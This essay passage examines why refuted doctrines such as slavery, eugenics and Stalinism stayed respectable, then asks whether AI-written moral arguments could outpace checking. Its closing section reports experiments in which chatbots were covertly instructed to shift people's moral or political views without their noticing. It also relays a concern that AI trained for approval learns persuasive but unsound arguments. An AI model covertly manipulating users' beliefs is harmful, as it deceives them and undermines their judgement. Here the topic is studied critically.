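Later critics of the Soviet government had much less evidence than Gareth Jones, who could walk through Ukrainian villages and report what he saw. The Soviet census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people, although Stalin had announced a population of 168 million for the end of 1933. The government suppressed the results and had several of the statisticians shot. Jarvis could use published tables to show that the American census contradicted itself, but nobody outside the Soviet government could check figures that it kept secret. Historians did not see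 the full returns until the Soviet Union was collapsing.

### Critics on the same side

Heron wanted eugenics to succeed, and Paul points out that Pearson, Punnett and most of the others who corrected the early eugenicists' genetics supported it too. Their corrections therefore changed the case for eugenics without weakening their support for it. Even Herbert Jennings, who did much to explain to the public how slowly selection works against a rare recessive trait, wrote in his book on human heredity that "every case saved is a gain."

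An old quarrel also distracted readers. Spencer and Paul (1998), in *The failure of a scientific critique*, treat the dispute over mental defect as part of the long, bitter fight between Pearson's statistical school and Mendel's followers. Heron worked for Pearson, so Davenport's supporters could dismiss him as an enemy of Mendelian genetics. They would have been partly right, since Heron was suspicious of Mendelian explanations. But his evidence that families in the American data contradicted the predicted pattern did not depend on his loyalties.

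### The Genetical Society votes for silence

William Bateson, who helped found Britain's Genetical Society in 1919, wanted geneticists to stay out of campaigns. In 1921 he warned the Eugenics Education Society that an applied science might swallow a pure one, as a female spider may eat her mate. He thought eugenics was a noble aim, but he wanted to protect genetics, then a young science, from pressure to be useful.

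Redcliffe Salaman, who studied the genetics of potatoes, came to think geneticists had made a mistake by keeping their distance from the eugenics movement. In September 1930, during the campaign for sterilisation, he wrote to *The Times* that geneticists had held themselves "rather sternly aloof" from the Eugenics Society and that "retribution has overtaken us." He feared that if geneticists said nothing, eugenicists could speak as though the whole profession agreed.

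The question became more urgent after Hitler took power. In the autumn of 1933 E. C. Richardson, a rabbit fancier and member of the Genetical Society, suggested that the society oppose the Nazis' "grossly unscientific attitude" towards Jews. As Richardson understood it, the committee preferred to wait until the Nazis had committed themselves more deeply. On 22 May 1934 *The Times* quoted a Nazi official, Wilhelm Kube, who defined a Jew as someone with more than 10 per cent of "Jewish blood".

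Richardson wrote to Haldane, the Society's president, the next day. He argued that the idea of inheritance by percentages of blood was widespread but had no scientific basis, and that the Society's officers should say so in *The Times*. Geneticists had known for a generation that parents pass on separate genes, not a mixture of their blood, and that two sisters may inherit quite different genes from the same grandparent. Other scientific societies were already speaking out. The anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith had written to *The Times* against Nazi race biology, probably on behalf of the Royal Anthropological Institute.

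Haldane detested Nazism and helped refugee scholars, and he told Richardson that he privately supported the idea. But he doubted that such a letter was the Society's business, and he feared that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting". He advised Richardson to propose a motion.

The Society held its annual meeting on 30 June at Down House, Charles Darwin's old home. Richardson moved that the committee be allowed to state the Society's views on any scientific question about heredity that arose in the press. Salaman, who was Jewish, seconded the motion. It lost by ten votes to five, and Haldane recorded the result in the minute book.

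The motion covered every question about heredity in the newspapers, including sterilisation, on which members disagreed. Some of the ten may have objected because they didn't want a committee to speak for them on sterilisation, not because they wanted to spare the Nazis. But they could have narrowed the motion to the claim about blood, which no competent geneticist defended.

Aylward and colleagues think the Society's authority might have made a difference. A statement from the Society would hardly have changed German policy, and individual British scientists did criticise Nazi race theory in public. But it might have helped British readers who could not tell whether Kube's percentages were respectable science. Haldane's fear of a split may have been reasonable for a small society, but he was weighing a danger to his colleagues against a benefit to outsiders who had no vote.

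American geneticists also kept many of their doubts private. In 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association because he thought it was claiming more than the science could support, but he explained this only in a letter to Davenport, the director at Cold Spring Harbor. In 1923 the president of the Carnegie Institution asked Morgan and other geneticists about the work at Cold Spring Harbor, and they told him that most of it was second- or third-rate. The Institution continued to fund the Eugenics Record Office there until 1939.

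Allen contrasts this with the response to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who argued in 1969 that the gap in average IQ scores between black and white Americans was genetic. The geneticist Richard Lewontin and the psychologist Leon Kamin soon publicly attacked his statistics and his use of old twin studies. Allen credits such criticism with limiting the theory's influence to about a decade, though *The Bell Curve* revived it in 1994. American attitudes to race had also changed greatly by 1969, so public criticism may not be the whole explanation.

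### Why Fisher's figure fell so quickly

In July 1924 Fisher published his estimate that sterilisation could reduce mental deficiency by 17 per cent in a generation. The estimate met little effective opposition until the summer of 1930, when the Eugenics Society began using it heavily. By the end of that year the Society had removed it from its main pamphlet. The refutation took about six years to arrive but was accepted within a few months, the reverse of the usual pattern.

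Alfred Tredgold's objection, that few certified patients had a certified parent, was easy to understand. Doctors respected his years with such patients and their families more than Fisher's mathematics. Calhoun had needed nothing from Jarvis or from free black New Yorkers, but Aylward and McGuire show that the Society needed something from Tredgold. It wanted the Central Association for Mental Welfare to support its bill, and he chaired the association's medical committee.

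Tredgold's side was also biased. The Association had used Punnett's gloomy forecast in its own pamphlets, although Fisher's figure came from the same calculation. But the Society could not win the Association's support by pointing this out.

The figure was also easy to give up, because the Society could drop it and keep the policy. In 1912 Davenport claimed that a single generation of segregation would reduce "the crop of defectives" to practically nothing. Punnett's calculation undermined this claim in 1917, and Paul finds that geneticists understood the mistake well by the early 1920s. Most eugenicists likewise stopped promising such quick results but went on supporting eugenics. Critics can apparently get a bad claim dropped quickly when its users have other reasons for the same conclusion, but dropping it then changes very little.

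This explanation does not fit the census. Defenders of slavery had plenty of other arguments and could have given up the insanity figures without weakening their case much, but they kept them. How much people would lose by giving up a claim therefore matters less when nobody whose support they need is asking them to give it up.

### Are the famous cases typical?

The table leaves out bad arguments that critics refuted promptly and everyone then forgot. Suppose that of 100 bad arguments, 90 collapse two years after a sound reply and 10 survive for 50 years. The average delay to acceptance is

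(90 × 2 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 6.8 years

A historian who has heard only of the ten survivors will estimate it at 50. Heron found a similar mistake in the American pedigrees. Some investigators had included only families with at least one mentally defective child, which guaranteed an excess of defective children. Paul warns that adding more cases chosen in the same way does not help. Several rows of the table are also related, because Hume, Morton, Gobineau and the users of the census defended much the same racial hierarchy.

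The table therefore cannot show how long a refutation usually takes to prevail. It can show which of the two delays was longer for doctrines that lasted, because selecting long-lived doctrines guarantees only that the delays add up to a long time. If these doctrines had survived because nobody could find the mistake, the delay before refutation would make up most of the time they lasted, but in eight of the nine cases it does not.

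In hindsight, however, the delay before refutation looks shorter than it felt at the time. Anyone can now see that Heron's reply was sound, but a reader in 1913 also met many bad criticisms of eugenics and could not be sure which ones would hold up. For that reader, the useful date was perhaps when there was a reliable way to recognise a good reply, rather than when the first one appeared.

The table also leaves out mistaken doctrines that educated people still accept, which makes the usual delay look shorter than it is. This bias works against the one from forgotten arguments, but there is no way to tell whether the two cancel out.

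## What ended the respectability of these doctrines?

If sound replies could be ignored for decades, something besides argument must have helped end the respectability of these doctrines. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a detailed account of what it was, using the abolition of slavery as her main case.

### Anderson's account of abolition

Anderson begins by arguing that people who can enforce their wishes and answer to nobody find it hard to tell what is right from what they want. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, quotes her view that power "stunts their moral imaginations and corrupts their moral reasoning".

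One of Anderson's examples is the French philosopher Condorcet, who held that slavery violated universal human rights but wanted to free the slaves over several decades. He imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their masters, whom he knew to be cruel, could meanwhile teach them to use freedom well. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she contrasts this with his demand for immediate equal rights for women, and suspects that he minded a delay less when the victims were black. He could have answered that he expected bloodshed from immediate emancipation but not from women's equality. Anderson thinks he imagined the bloodshed so readily because he was privileged and had no contact with slaves.

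Arguments from principle did little to correct this bias. Most slaveholders already accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of souls before God, and disputed only what these principles required. The South Carolina minister James Henley Thornwell wrote in 1850 that, under the Golden Rule, a master should treat a slave as he would think it right to be treated if he were a slave himself. Arguments that relied on slaveholders imagining themselves in the slave's place, like Lincoln's about A and B, had the same weakness.

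Anderson thinks action changed more minds than argument did. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while no comparable number of free workers went south to be enslaved. Slaves also broke tools, which Cartwright had classed as a symptom of disease and Anderson counts as resistance to slavery. Former slaves published accounts of what had happened to them. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions or gave up sugar, and she treats their numbers as evidence against slavery too, because she thinks moral rules are rules that everyone living under them could accept.

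John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was already devout when he captained slave ships, and he had no scruples about the trade. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of one of Anderson's lectures, he looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues that we can judge a change in moral opinion by how it came about. This is her reply to a sceptic who could say that opinion had merely changed, and that we call the change progress because we share the result. If people changed their minds through methods that reduce bias, or by trying a new arrangement and learning from it, we have some reason to trust their conclusions. She compares this to a drug trial in which neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug. The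 trial can still give a wrong answer, but it deserves more confidence than a doctor's hunch.

Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a series of experiments in free labour that partly corrected racist beliefs. The results were hard to interpret at the time. Many freed people left the sugar fields to grow food on their own plots and worked shorter hours. White observers called this laziness, although they admired the same independence in white farmers. Guelzo, reviewing the historian Seymour Drescher, describes the early results in Haiti and Sierra Leone as less than encouraging, and Drescher concludes that Britain continued with emancipation because of its ideology, despite the evidence.

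Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed slaves would massacre white people. On 1 August 1838 the last of nearly 800,000 slaves in Britain's colonies became fully free. No massacre followed, but politicians in the American South continued to predict one.

### Does the theory fit the history?

Anderson draws a general rule from a few cases, mostly American. She holds that the powerful seldom listen until they can no longer routinely enforce their wishes, and that the oppressed must themselves take part in the struggle. This rule does not always hold, since Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, though cattle cannot organise to demand better treatment.

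British abolition is also a poor fit, as Tam points out. Slaves in the colonies had no equal or direct part in the campaign that began in 1787, and nearly all the petition signers were white. Animal Charity Evaluators report a consensus among historians that fear of slave uprisings did little to bring about the Act of 1807, and that opponents of abolition invoked this fear more often than supporters did. But Tam's account understates the role of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave whose autobiography of 1789 sold widely and who toured Britain to speak about it. Revolt mattered more later. In the winter of 1831–32 tens of thousands of slaves rebelled in Jamaica, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them. Parliament voted to end slavery in the colonies in 1833.

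The American South fits only part of the theory. Anderson is right that slaveholders did not listen to abolitionists while they held power, but losing it did not persuade most of them either. The Union army defeated them, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and many of them defended their cause for the rest of their lives. Slavery was already illegal when their grandchildren learned that it was wrong.

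### Honour, money and luck

In *The Honor Code*, Appiah (2010) argues that people may know for centuries that a practice is wrong and stop only when it becomes dishonourable. Chinese critics had condemned the binding of girls' feet long before 1898, when the reformer Kang Youwei complained that nothing else made China look so ridiculous abroad. In one rural area south of Beijing, 99 per cent of women had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919.

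Appiah thinks honour worked against British slavery in three ways. Britain wanted to look better than its American and French rivals, industrial towns competed to send the largest petitions, and working people came to feel that slavery insulted everyone who worked with their hands. Tam also believes national honour did more against slavery than moral inquiry did.

The historian David Brion Davis, writing in The New York Review of Books, finds Appiah's account illuminating but objects to explaining so much by a single cause. Appiah treats the moral arguments against slavery as old and unchanging, but Davis replies that hardly anyone had heard them until the late eighteenth century. The Quakers, remembered as slavery's earliest enemies, held and traded slaves until they resolved to stop around 1760. Davis also notes that Appiah never mentions the culture of honour in the American South. This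 omission damages the theory, because Southern gentlemen thought honour required them to defend slavery. Honour can make people act on the judgement that owning slaves is shameful, but someone first has to convince them of it.

Economic interests also explain part of the change. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline. Drescher and others later showed that the slave system was still growing when Parliament abolished the slave trade. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) tested a subtler economic explanation, using about 12,000 petitions and the votes of MPs. Industrialising parishes sent more petitions, and manufacturers in Parliament were more likely to vote against slavery. Only one of these manufacturers had links to slave ownership, compared with 30 per cent of MPs with merchant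 interests, 15 per cent of the gentry and 7 per cent of the nobility.

Noblemen were if anything less favourable to abolition than merchants, though they should have been more favourable if money had decided everything. Manufacturers also talked more about harm and fairness than other MPs, even in debates that weren't about slavery. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that both values and interests mattered, which suggests that arguments against slavery did best among people who had little to lose by accepting them.

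The philosopher Pleasants (2018) doubts that ignorance was ever the main problem. In his view, people went along with slavery because they could not conceive of doing without it. This helps to explain why slavery's defenders relied so heavily on the claim that it was necessary. His view still leaves room for argument, because whether a society can do without slavery is a factual question, and abolitionists spent much of their time on it.

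In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown describes a wide gap between disapproving of slavery and acting against it. Many Britons were horrified when they learned about the slave trade but carried on as before, which he compares to the way many people now feel about eating meat. The American Revolution made the subject politically useful. Patriots blamed British merchants for the trade, the British blamed American planters for slavery, and in doing so both sides admitted that a wrong was being done.

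In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown called the abolitions of the nineteenth century "very unlikely". In the other interview he claimed only that they were not inevitable, which is easier to defend because we can't rerun history to measure how likely they were. Abolition could be reversed. France freed its colonial slaves in 1794, restored slavery in 1802 and abolished it again only in 1848. Brown goes too far when he says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure, because the slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had forced abolition there forty years before Britain's Act.

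### What argument could do

Crawford (2002), a political scientist, examined five hundred years of colonial history and concluded that ethical arguments helped end slavery, forced labour and eventually colonial rule. In *Argument and Change in World Politics*, she argues that governments have to give reasons for their policies because they need other people's cooperation and long-term coercion is very expensive. Opponents can then reject the goal, deny that the policy will achieve it, or show that the conclusion does not follow.

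So many things changed at once that historians cannot isolate the effect of argument, but two British laws give some idea of it. In 1806 abolitionists persuaded Parliament to ban British slave trading with foreign colonies by presenting the ban as a measure against France, and said little about morality. The next year they argued openly from justice and humanity, and the Commons voted 283 to 16 to abolish the rest of the trade. Abolitionists had been publishing the moral case for decades, and they won easily with it once the first law had reduced what was at stake.

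Crawford opens *Decolonizing bodies*, her chapter on slavery, by quoting the Quaker Elizabeth Heyrick, who urged people to stop buying sugar in an 1824 pamphlet. Heyrick complained that campaigners had lost too much time in argument and needed something "more efficient than words".

On 5 July 1852, Frederick Douglass spoke about Independence Day at the invitation of an antislavery society in Rochester, New York. He refused to argue that slavery was wrong, saying that the country needed "not light" but fire. Everyone already knew that slavery was wrong for himself, he said, and debating it would insult his listeners' understanding. He also refused to prove that slaves were human. Virginia punished seventy-two crimes with death if a black man committed them, but only two if a white man did, and Douglass observed that nobody makes such laws for animals.

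Yaure (2018), in *Deliberation and Emancipation*, thinks Douglass had a strategic reason for refusing to argue that slaves are human. If he had argued it, he would have accepted that the question was open, and slaveholders had the power to influence any inquiry into it. Martin Delany, another black abolitionist, shared this worry but doubted that a plain declaration of equality would work better, because white listeners would hear it as one more claim to assess.

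Douglass's refusal to argue was partly rhetorical, since his remark about Virginia's laws is itself a good argument. Two years later he argued at length against Morton and Nott. He seems to have thought that argument was useful for refuting a false claim about skulls, but nearly useless with people who already accepted the principle and did nothing. His listeners in Rochester fit Brown's account of the gap between opinion and action, because they held the right opinion but did not act on it.

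### Eugenics after 1945

Scientific criticism damaged eugenics before the war did. The Carnegie Institution closed the Eugenics Record Office at the end of 1939, before people abroad knew that German doctors were about to kill tens of thousands of patients. Harry Laughlin, who ran the office, had probably also become an embarrassment because of his links with Germany, which included an honorary degree he accepted from Heidelberg in 1936.

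Nazi crimes then discredited the word "eugenics". The journal *Annals of Eugenics* became the *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954, and Britain's Eugenics Society eventually renamed itself after Galton. But the Nuremberg courts did not condemn sterilisation laws as such, and some defendants cited American ones in their defence.

Compulsory sterilisation continued for decades after the Second World War. North Carolina carried out most of its roughly 7,600 operations after 1945. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, and officials pressed many of them to agree. Japanese doctors sterilised some 16,500 people without their consent under a eugenic law that lasted from 1948 to 1996. The news from Germany is unlikely to have discredited the practice by itself, since Japan passed this law after the news was out.

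The U.S. Supreme Court had set one limit in 1942, when it struck down an Oklahoma law that allowed the state to sterilise repeat thieves but exempted embezzlers. It did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*. Forced sterilisation lost much of its remaining support when the public learned about its victims. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two black sisters, aged 12 and 14, whose mother could not read and had signed the consent form with an X. The family sued, and the case led to federal rules on consent. Heron and Morgan had disproved the genetics half a century earlier, but the principle behind the laws survived until patients challenged it in court.

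### Khrushchev, Hungary and Solzhenitsyn

On 25 February 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a closed session of the party congress that Stalin had used torture to obtain false confessions. He said the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Critics had been saying such things for twenty years. Communists could dismiss Koestler or Trotsky as an enemy, but they could hardly dismiss the head of the party that way.

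Khrushchev's account was selective. He mourned loyal communists, said almost nothing about peasants, defended collectivisation and did not clear Bukharin. A believer could accept all of it and still conclude that the system was sound and Stalin was to blame.

That became harder in November, when Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary, killing about 2,500 Hungarians. Peter Fryer, the correspondent for the British communist newspaper the *Daily Worker*, reported what he saw and resigned when his editors suppressed his reports. The British Communist Party lost about a quarter of its members within two years, though Hobsbawm stayed. Lukács, who had once defended revolutionary terror, joined the reformist Hungarian government as minister of culture, and the Soviet authorities deported him to Romania.

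In *The Gulag Archipelago*, published in Paris from December 1973, the novelist and former prisoner Alexander Solzhenitsyn attacked what remained of the defence. He drew on the testimony of 227 witnesses and traced the camps back to Lenin, so readers could no longer blame Stalin alone. The book had an enormous effect in France, although survivors had already described the camps in French courtrooms in 1949. The historian Michael Christofferson argues that French intellectuals took up the subject in the 1970s partly because they feared that the French Communists would soon enter government.

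Argument probably played a larger part in discrediting communism than in discrediting the other doctrines. Communists could see from events that something had gone badly wrong, but not what it was. People leaving the party could find an explanation in what Dewey, Camus and Aron had already written.

### Defeat and its limits in Germany

Nazism lost its respectability because Germany was defeated, and argument contributed very little. The Allies destroyed the regime, occupied the country and banned the party. Many Germans still believed part of the doctrine after it stopped being respectable. In surveys that the American authorities ran between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 per cent of people in their zone called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out.

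The Nuremberg trials helped discredit these doctrines by putting the Nazi regime's own documents on record. In the doctors' trial, the court convicted 16 of 23 defendants and sentenced seven to death. A separate court tried judges and justice ministry officials.

Most of the professions were never held to account for their part in Nazi rule. Of 170 senior lawyers who worked in the West German justice ministry between 1949 and 1973, 90 had belonged to the Nazi Party, according to a study the German government published in 2016. Werner Heyde, a psychiatrist who had helped run T-4, worked under a false name in northern Germany until 1959 and wrote expert opinions for the courts, although several officials and colleagues knew who he was. Heidegger was teaching again by 1951. Schmitt never regained his professorship, but younger lawyers visited him.

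Opinion changed more deeply as a new generation grew up and asked what its parents had done. During the Frankfurt trial of Auschwitz guards, from 1963 to 1965, newspapers carried survivors' testimony for months. The law changed more slowly, and it was January 2025 before the German parliament expressly recognised the victims of forced sterilisation and of the killing of patients as people whom the Nazi regime had persecuted.

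### Where the doctrines have returned

Hardly anyone now defends slavery in public, but in October 2014 Islamic State argued in its magazine, from scripture and medieval law, that its fighters could enslave women of the Yazidi minority in Iraq. More than 120 Muslim scholars had already told the group's leader in an open letter that Islam forbids the return of slavery. In January 2026 the Afghan human rights organisation Rawadari published a new Taliban code for criminal courts, whose wording covers both free and enslaved offenders.

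Scientific racism survives mainly outside universities. *The New York Times* reported in January 2026 that fringe researchers had obtained data on more than 20,000 American children from a federal study and used it in papers claiming to find racial differences in intelligence. In a milder dispute, a March 2025 presidential order, *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History*, criticised a Smithsonian exhibition for promoting the view that race is not a biological reality. Unlike Morton's work, the order does not rank races.

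Eugenics has come back as a service for parents. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began marketing genetic predictions of intelligence to couples choosing among embryos. Nobody compels these couples, so the objection that defeated the sterilisation laws does not apply. But the predictions are weak for any single embryo, and in selling them the companies assume, as Galton did, that people can agree on which children are better.

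People still face consequences for praising Hitler. In October 2025, Politico published leaked messages in which one leader of a Young Republican group wrote that he loved Hitler and others joked about gas chambers. Several of the leaders then lost their jobs.

Stalin's reputation has recovered much further. In May 2025 the Moscow metro unveiled a replica of a monument to him that the authorities had removed in the 1960s. That July a congress of Russia's Communist Party declared Khrushchev's 1956 speech a mistake. Stalin's admirers now usually praise the victory over Germany and a strong state, and say much less about the free society that Merleau-Ponty had been prepared to wait for.

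## What does this history suggest about moral arguments written by AI?

Very few people in 1837 could have written William Harper's memoir, and those who could would have needed weeks. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to argue for almost any moral conclusion and get a fluent case within a minute. Checking the case still takes time, because somebody has to look up the facts and write out the hidden premise, and no experiment settles a question of right and wrong. AI may therefore produce convincing arguments for false moral conclusions faster than people can check them.

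### When nearly every conclusion has a good argument

In the earlier example of 1,000 shocking conclusions, a convincing argument raised the probability of a conclusion from 2 per cent to 5.8. That assumed that 30 per cent of the false conclusions had such arguments. Suppose AI raises this figure to 85 per cent. There are still 18 convincing arguments for true conclusions, but now there are 833 for false ones, and the probability is

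18 / (18 + 833) ≈ 2.1 per cent

A convincing argument is then almost no evidence that its conclusion is true. Readers who don't notice the change will be nearly three times as confident in the conclusion as they should be, while those who do notice may stop listening to surprising moral arguments altogether. That would also be a loss, because the case against slavery was once surprising.

To bring the probability that a remaining argument is good back to 5.8 per cent, readers would have to reject about 65 per cent of the bad arguments and none of the good ones. AI could write refutations, but these help only if they work better against bad arguments than against good ones. If they persuade readers to reject 80 per cent of both kinds, 3.6 good arguments and about 167 bad ones remain, and the probability is still 2.1 per cent.

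Nobody has measured how many false moral conclusions AI can argue for convincingly, and 85 per cent may be far too high.

### Where the bad arguments might come from

In 2018 the computer scientist Wei Dai described how AI could lead people's values astray even if it was trying to help them. Engineers can fool an image-recognition program by changing a picture in ways no person would notice, and such programs often fail on pictures unlike the ones they learned from. Dai thought human values probably have similar weaknesses. People form their moral reactions in a narrow range of circumstances, so an AI system that quickly gives them great power may put them in situations where those reactions are little better than random. A system that searches hard for whatever people like best may also find things that merely trigger their approval, as designers of addictive games do. Dai included arguments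 among these things, so someone who asks for help with a moral question might get an answer that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

Dai also expected deliberate manipulation to be easier than defence against it. Anyone training a system to change minds can check whether people now agree. Training a system to protect minds is harder because the system has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a good test for that. The Eugenics Society could count the doctors who supported its bill, but the doctors could not have used a similar count to find out whether Fisher's number had misled them.

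One critic replied that people can reason explicitly, and that such reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that reasoning and gut feeling can check each other, but pointed out that both may be wrong in the same direction. He suggested Nazism as a case of some people exploiting this weakness in others. The example is imperfect because the Nazis also had police, censorship and a war, so their success is weak evidence of what words alone can do.

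Another critic asked how people's values could be mistaken at all if those values are themselves the standard. Merleau-Ponty's change of mind suggests an answer. In 1955 he abandoned what he had argued in 1947. He had learned more about the Soviet Union and judged it by things he already cared about, so he needed no outside standard.

In 2026 Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk and wants companies to pause work on the most advanced systems, traced the problem to training. Suppose a developer tries to make an AI better at moral philosophy by having it write arguments and rewarding the ones that professional philosophers rate highly. This rewards whatever makes philosophers approve, which is only partly soundness. If the system writes 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are sound, and the philosophers approve 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the others, the developer will reward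 80 sound arguments and 180 unsound ones. The system will then learn mostly from unsound arguments.

Better judges would help, but it is hard to identify them. A developer who had chosen the leading geneticists as judges in 1912 would probably have produced an AI that argued very well for eugenics.

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025), a philosopher at Liverpool, worries more about how many arguments AI can produce and who controls them than about how skilful they are. McKenna describes public debate as a "marketplace of arguments" that works well when it supplies a fair sample from each side. Thinking up arguments and getting them published used to take work, which limited how far anyone could flood the marketplace. AI removes most of that work, but only a few companies can build the leading systems. Even if those companies mean well and promote only what they believe, they could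 decide which arguments most people ever encounter.

McKenna argues that changing one's mind is the sensible response when a chatbot gives good reasons to, and so rejects the simpler complaint that being persuaded by AI is irrational.

The historical cases support McKenna's worry about domination, but in most of them force mattered more than the volume of arguments. Southern states made antislavery writing a crime, and the Soviet government hid its own census. A company that floods public debate with arguments can't stop readers from asking a rival's chatbot for the other side, though many may never think to ask.

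### Chatbots and moral judgement

Researchers can hardly test whether a chatbot could argue people into accepting slavery, so the closest experiments use much milder questions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight everyday wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). These included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

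Participants rated each case, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the case again. For four cases, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the cases again. Their ratings that started above the midpoint averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 just after it and 6.8 two weeks later. Only 26 people had ratings that started below the midpoint, and these rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings of the control cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them.

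The immediate shift looks real, but the lasting one is harder to interpret. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again. Ratings for control cases that started high also fell over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger with time, but the extra movement was too small to distinguish from chance.

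The control conversations were not about morality, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about a case for five more minutes. Participants also barely changed their views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved, so their ratings may have changed more than their convictions did.

This experiment also leaves unclear whether people responded to the chatbot's reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested that directly. In one of its dilemmas, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that a buyer online would pay $300. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice to put either others or themselves first, and their answers tended to follow the advice. It made no difference whether they thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a man with a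 doctorate in philosophy, although they considered the philosopher more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems, and some of them got absurd answers. It told one person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. When the chatbot later gave sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma, the people who had received absurd answers followed it about as much as those who had received good ones.

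In the third study, 663 people received advice to take the selfish option, in one of three forms. Some read good reasons for it. Others read only a recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The rest read nonsense, for example that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at the lower price. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale. Good reasons had no larger effect, although people thought more highly of the chatbot when it gave good reasons. The nonsense moved answers about 7 points away from selfishness.

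Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong. If so, a chatbot could mislead people with very little sophistry. Nearly every argument from Aristotle to Merleau-Ponty would also have passed that check, because none of these thinkers relied on a claim as obviously absurd as a laptop being sentient. Only Cartwright's claim that slaves ran away because of a disease might have failed it, as it did among Northern doctors.

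But reasons probably matter more when the conclusion is shocking. These were small dilemmas, and most people can think of their own reasons for taking an extra $100. Few would accept Binding's conclusion just because a chatbot recommended it in one sentence.

Moral questions have no answer key, so neither experiment could show whether the chatbot had led people into error. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, avoided this problem by using a quiz. They recruited 1,242 Americans as quiz takers or persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, and most did so while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model much weaker than current ones, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The most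 accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned bonuses.

When the AI argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent with a human persuader. This lowered the AI group's accuracy to 55 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for people who took the quiz alone. When the AI argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82 per cent. Over both kinds of question, people who talked to the AI were right about 69 per cent of the time, no more often than people working alone, but their average confidence was higher, at 79 per cent against 67.

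The AI's lead over human persuaders shrank by about a point with each question, perhaps because people became warier. The quiz covered only trivia and short-term forecasts, and participants were not allowed to look anything up. A moral argument might persuade less, because people care more about the answer. But the quiz takers learned most of the right answers at the end, while someone misled by a moral argument may never find out.

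### Experiments on political opinion

Political experiments have been much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British political issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to do research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did on a 100-point scale, and coaching them with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. But when the researchers limited AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length, the two sides tied. The debaters had averaged 54 words a reply and the AI 294, so its advantage seems to come from how much it writes.

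*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had already linked a chatbot's persuasiveness to the number of factual claims it makes. According to the psychologist Tom Stafford's summary in *Language models are persuasive*, telling a chatbot to offer facts and evidence worked better than any of the psychological techniques the researchers tried. The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, but the inaccuracy did not itself seem to make them more persuasive.

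In most such experiments, researchers pay people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, it argued covertly against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 21 points, though the researchers measured this immediately afterwards, so some of the effect may have faded.

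Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to prompt discussion of it, but the chatbot still never mentioned it to 40 per cent of the group.

### Excuses on request

These political experiments used AI to try to change people's opinions. Many of the historical writers, however, wrote for readers who already agreed with them and wanted a justification. Such readers would raise the subject with a chatbot themselves.

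Schwitzgebel and Ellis noted that even wishful believers need a minimally plausible reason, and a chatbot can nearly always supply one. Like Paulding, the outsider whom Harper praised, it may also look impartial because it has no interest of its own to protect. But the user's interest shapes the argument through the request.

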